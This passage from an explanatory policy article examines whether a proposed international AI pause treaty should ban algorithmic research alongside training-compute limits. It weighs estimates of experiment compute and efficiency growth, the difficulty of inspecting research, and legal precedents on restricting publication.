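Here *x* is how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. If experiments a thousandth of the size are reliable, *x* is 1,000. In this model the elasticity was about zero, so a company with half as many experiments could not make up for the loss by hiring more researchers.

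The data can't show which model is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which in effect fixes the number of experiments in the second model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive.

A cap could also encourage research into methods that need less compute, which could help developers build more capable models below the training threshold. Barnett thinks researchers with little compute might turn to such methods. Epoch AI notes that companies short of compute already have a reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it.

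### The dispute over restricting research

One argument for exempting research is that safety work often needs small training runs. But inspectors could not always distinguish this work from efforts to make models more capable, as with the runs that OpenAI continued in August 2026.

A ban would also restrict much ordinary science. The draft treaty forbids members to fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and Scher's list includes official review before publication. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons as secret as soon as someone creates it, even in private work. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*. Until 1996, American export rules classified cryptography as a defence article, which held back its development and use by private companies.

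Scher and colleagues reply that better algorithms would soon undermine a limit on training alone. They fear that ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and they don't want governments to monitor those computers. A different approach to AI might need few chips from the start. They want the ban to be narrow, and point out that the biologists at Asilomar agreed to give up specific experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

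The two sides disagree partly about values and partly about whether progress depends on large experiments. If it does, governments can slow research by controlling chips and leave scientists free to think and publish. If researchers can make progress with only a few servers, controlling chips won't be enough, and governments will have to restrict research itself during a long pause or accept that the training limit will weaken.

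They also need to know how fast small models are improving. The drafters assume efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of only 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold, the compute needed for a given ability would take more than 11 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of about four, and dangerous models on ordinary computers would be a more distant worry. Over a six-week pause, efficiency gains would be modest at any of these rates, and a ban on research would do more harm than good.

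Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on experimental compute in each area of research, and how that changes over time. These figures could help settle the argument without revealing any algorithms.
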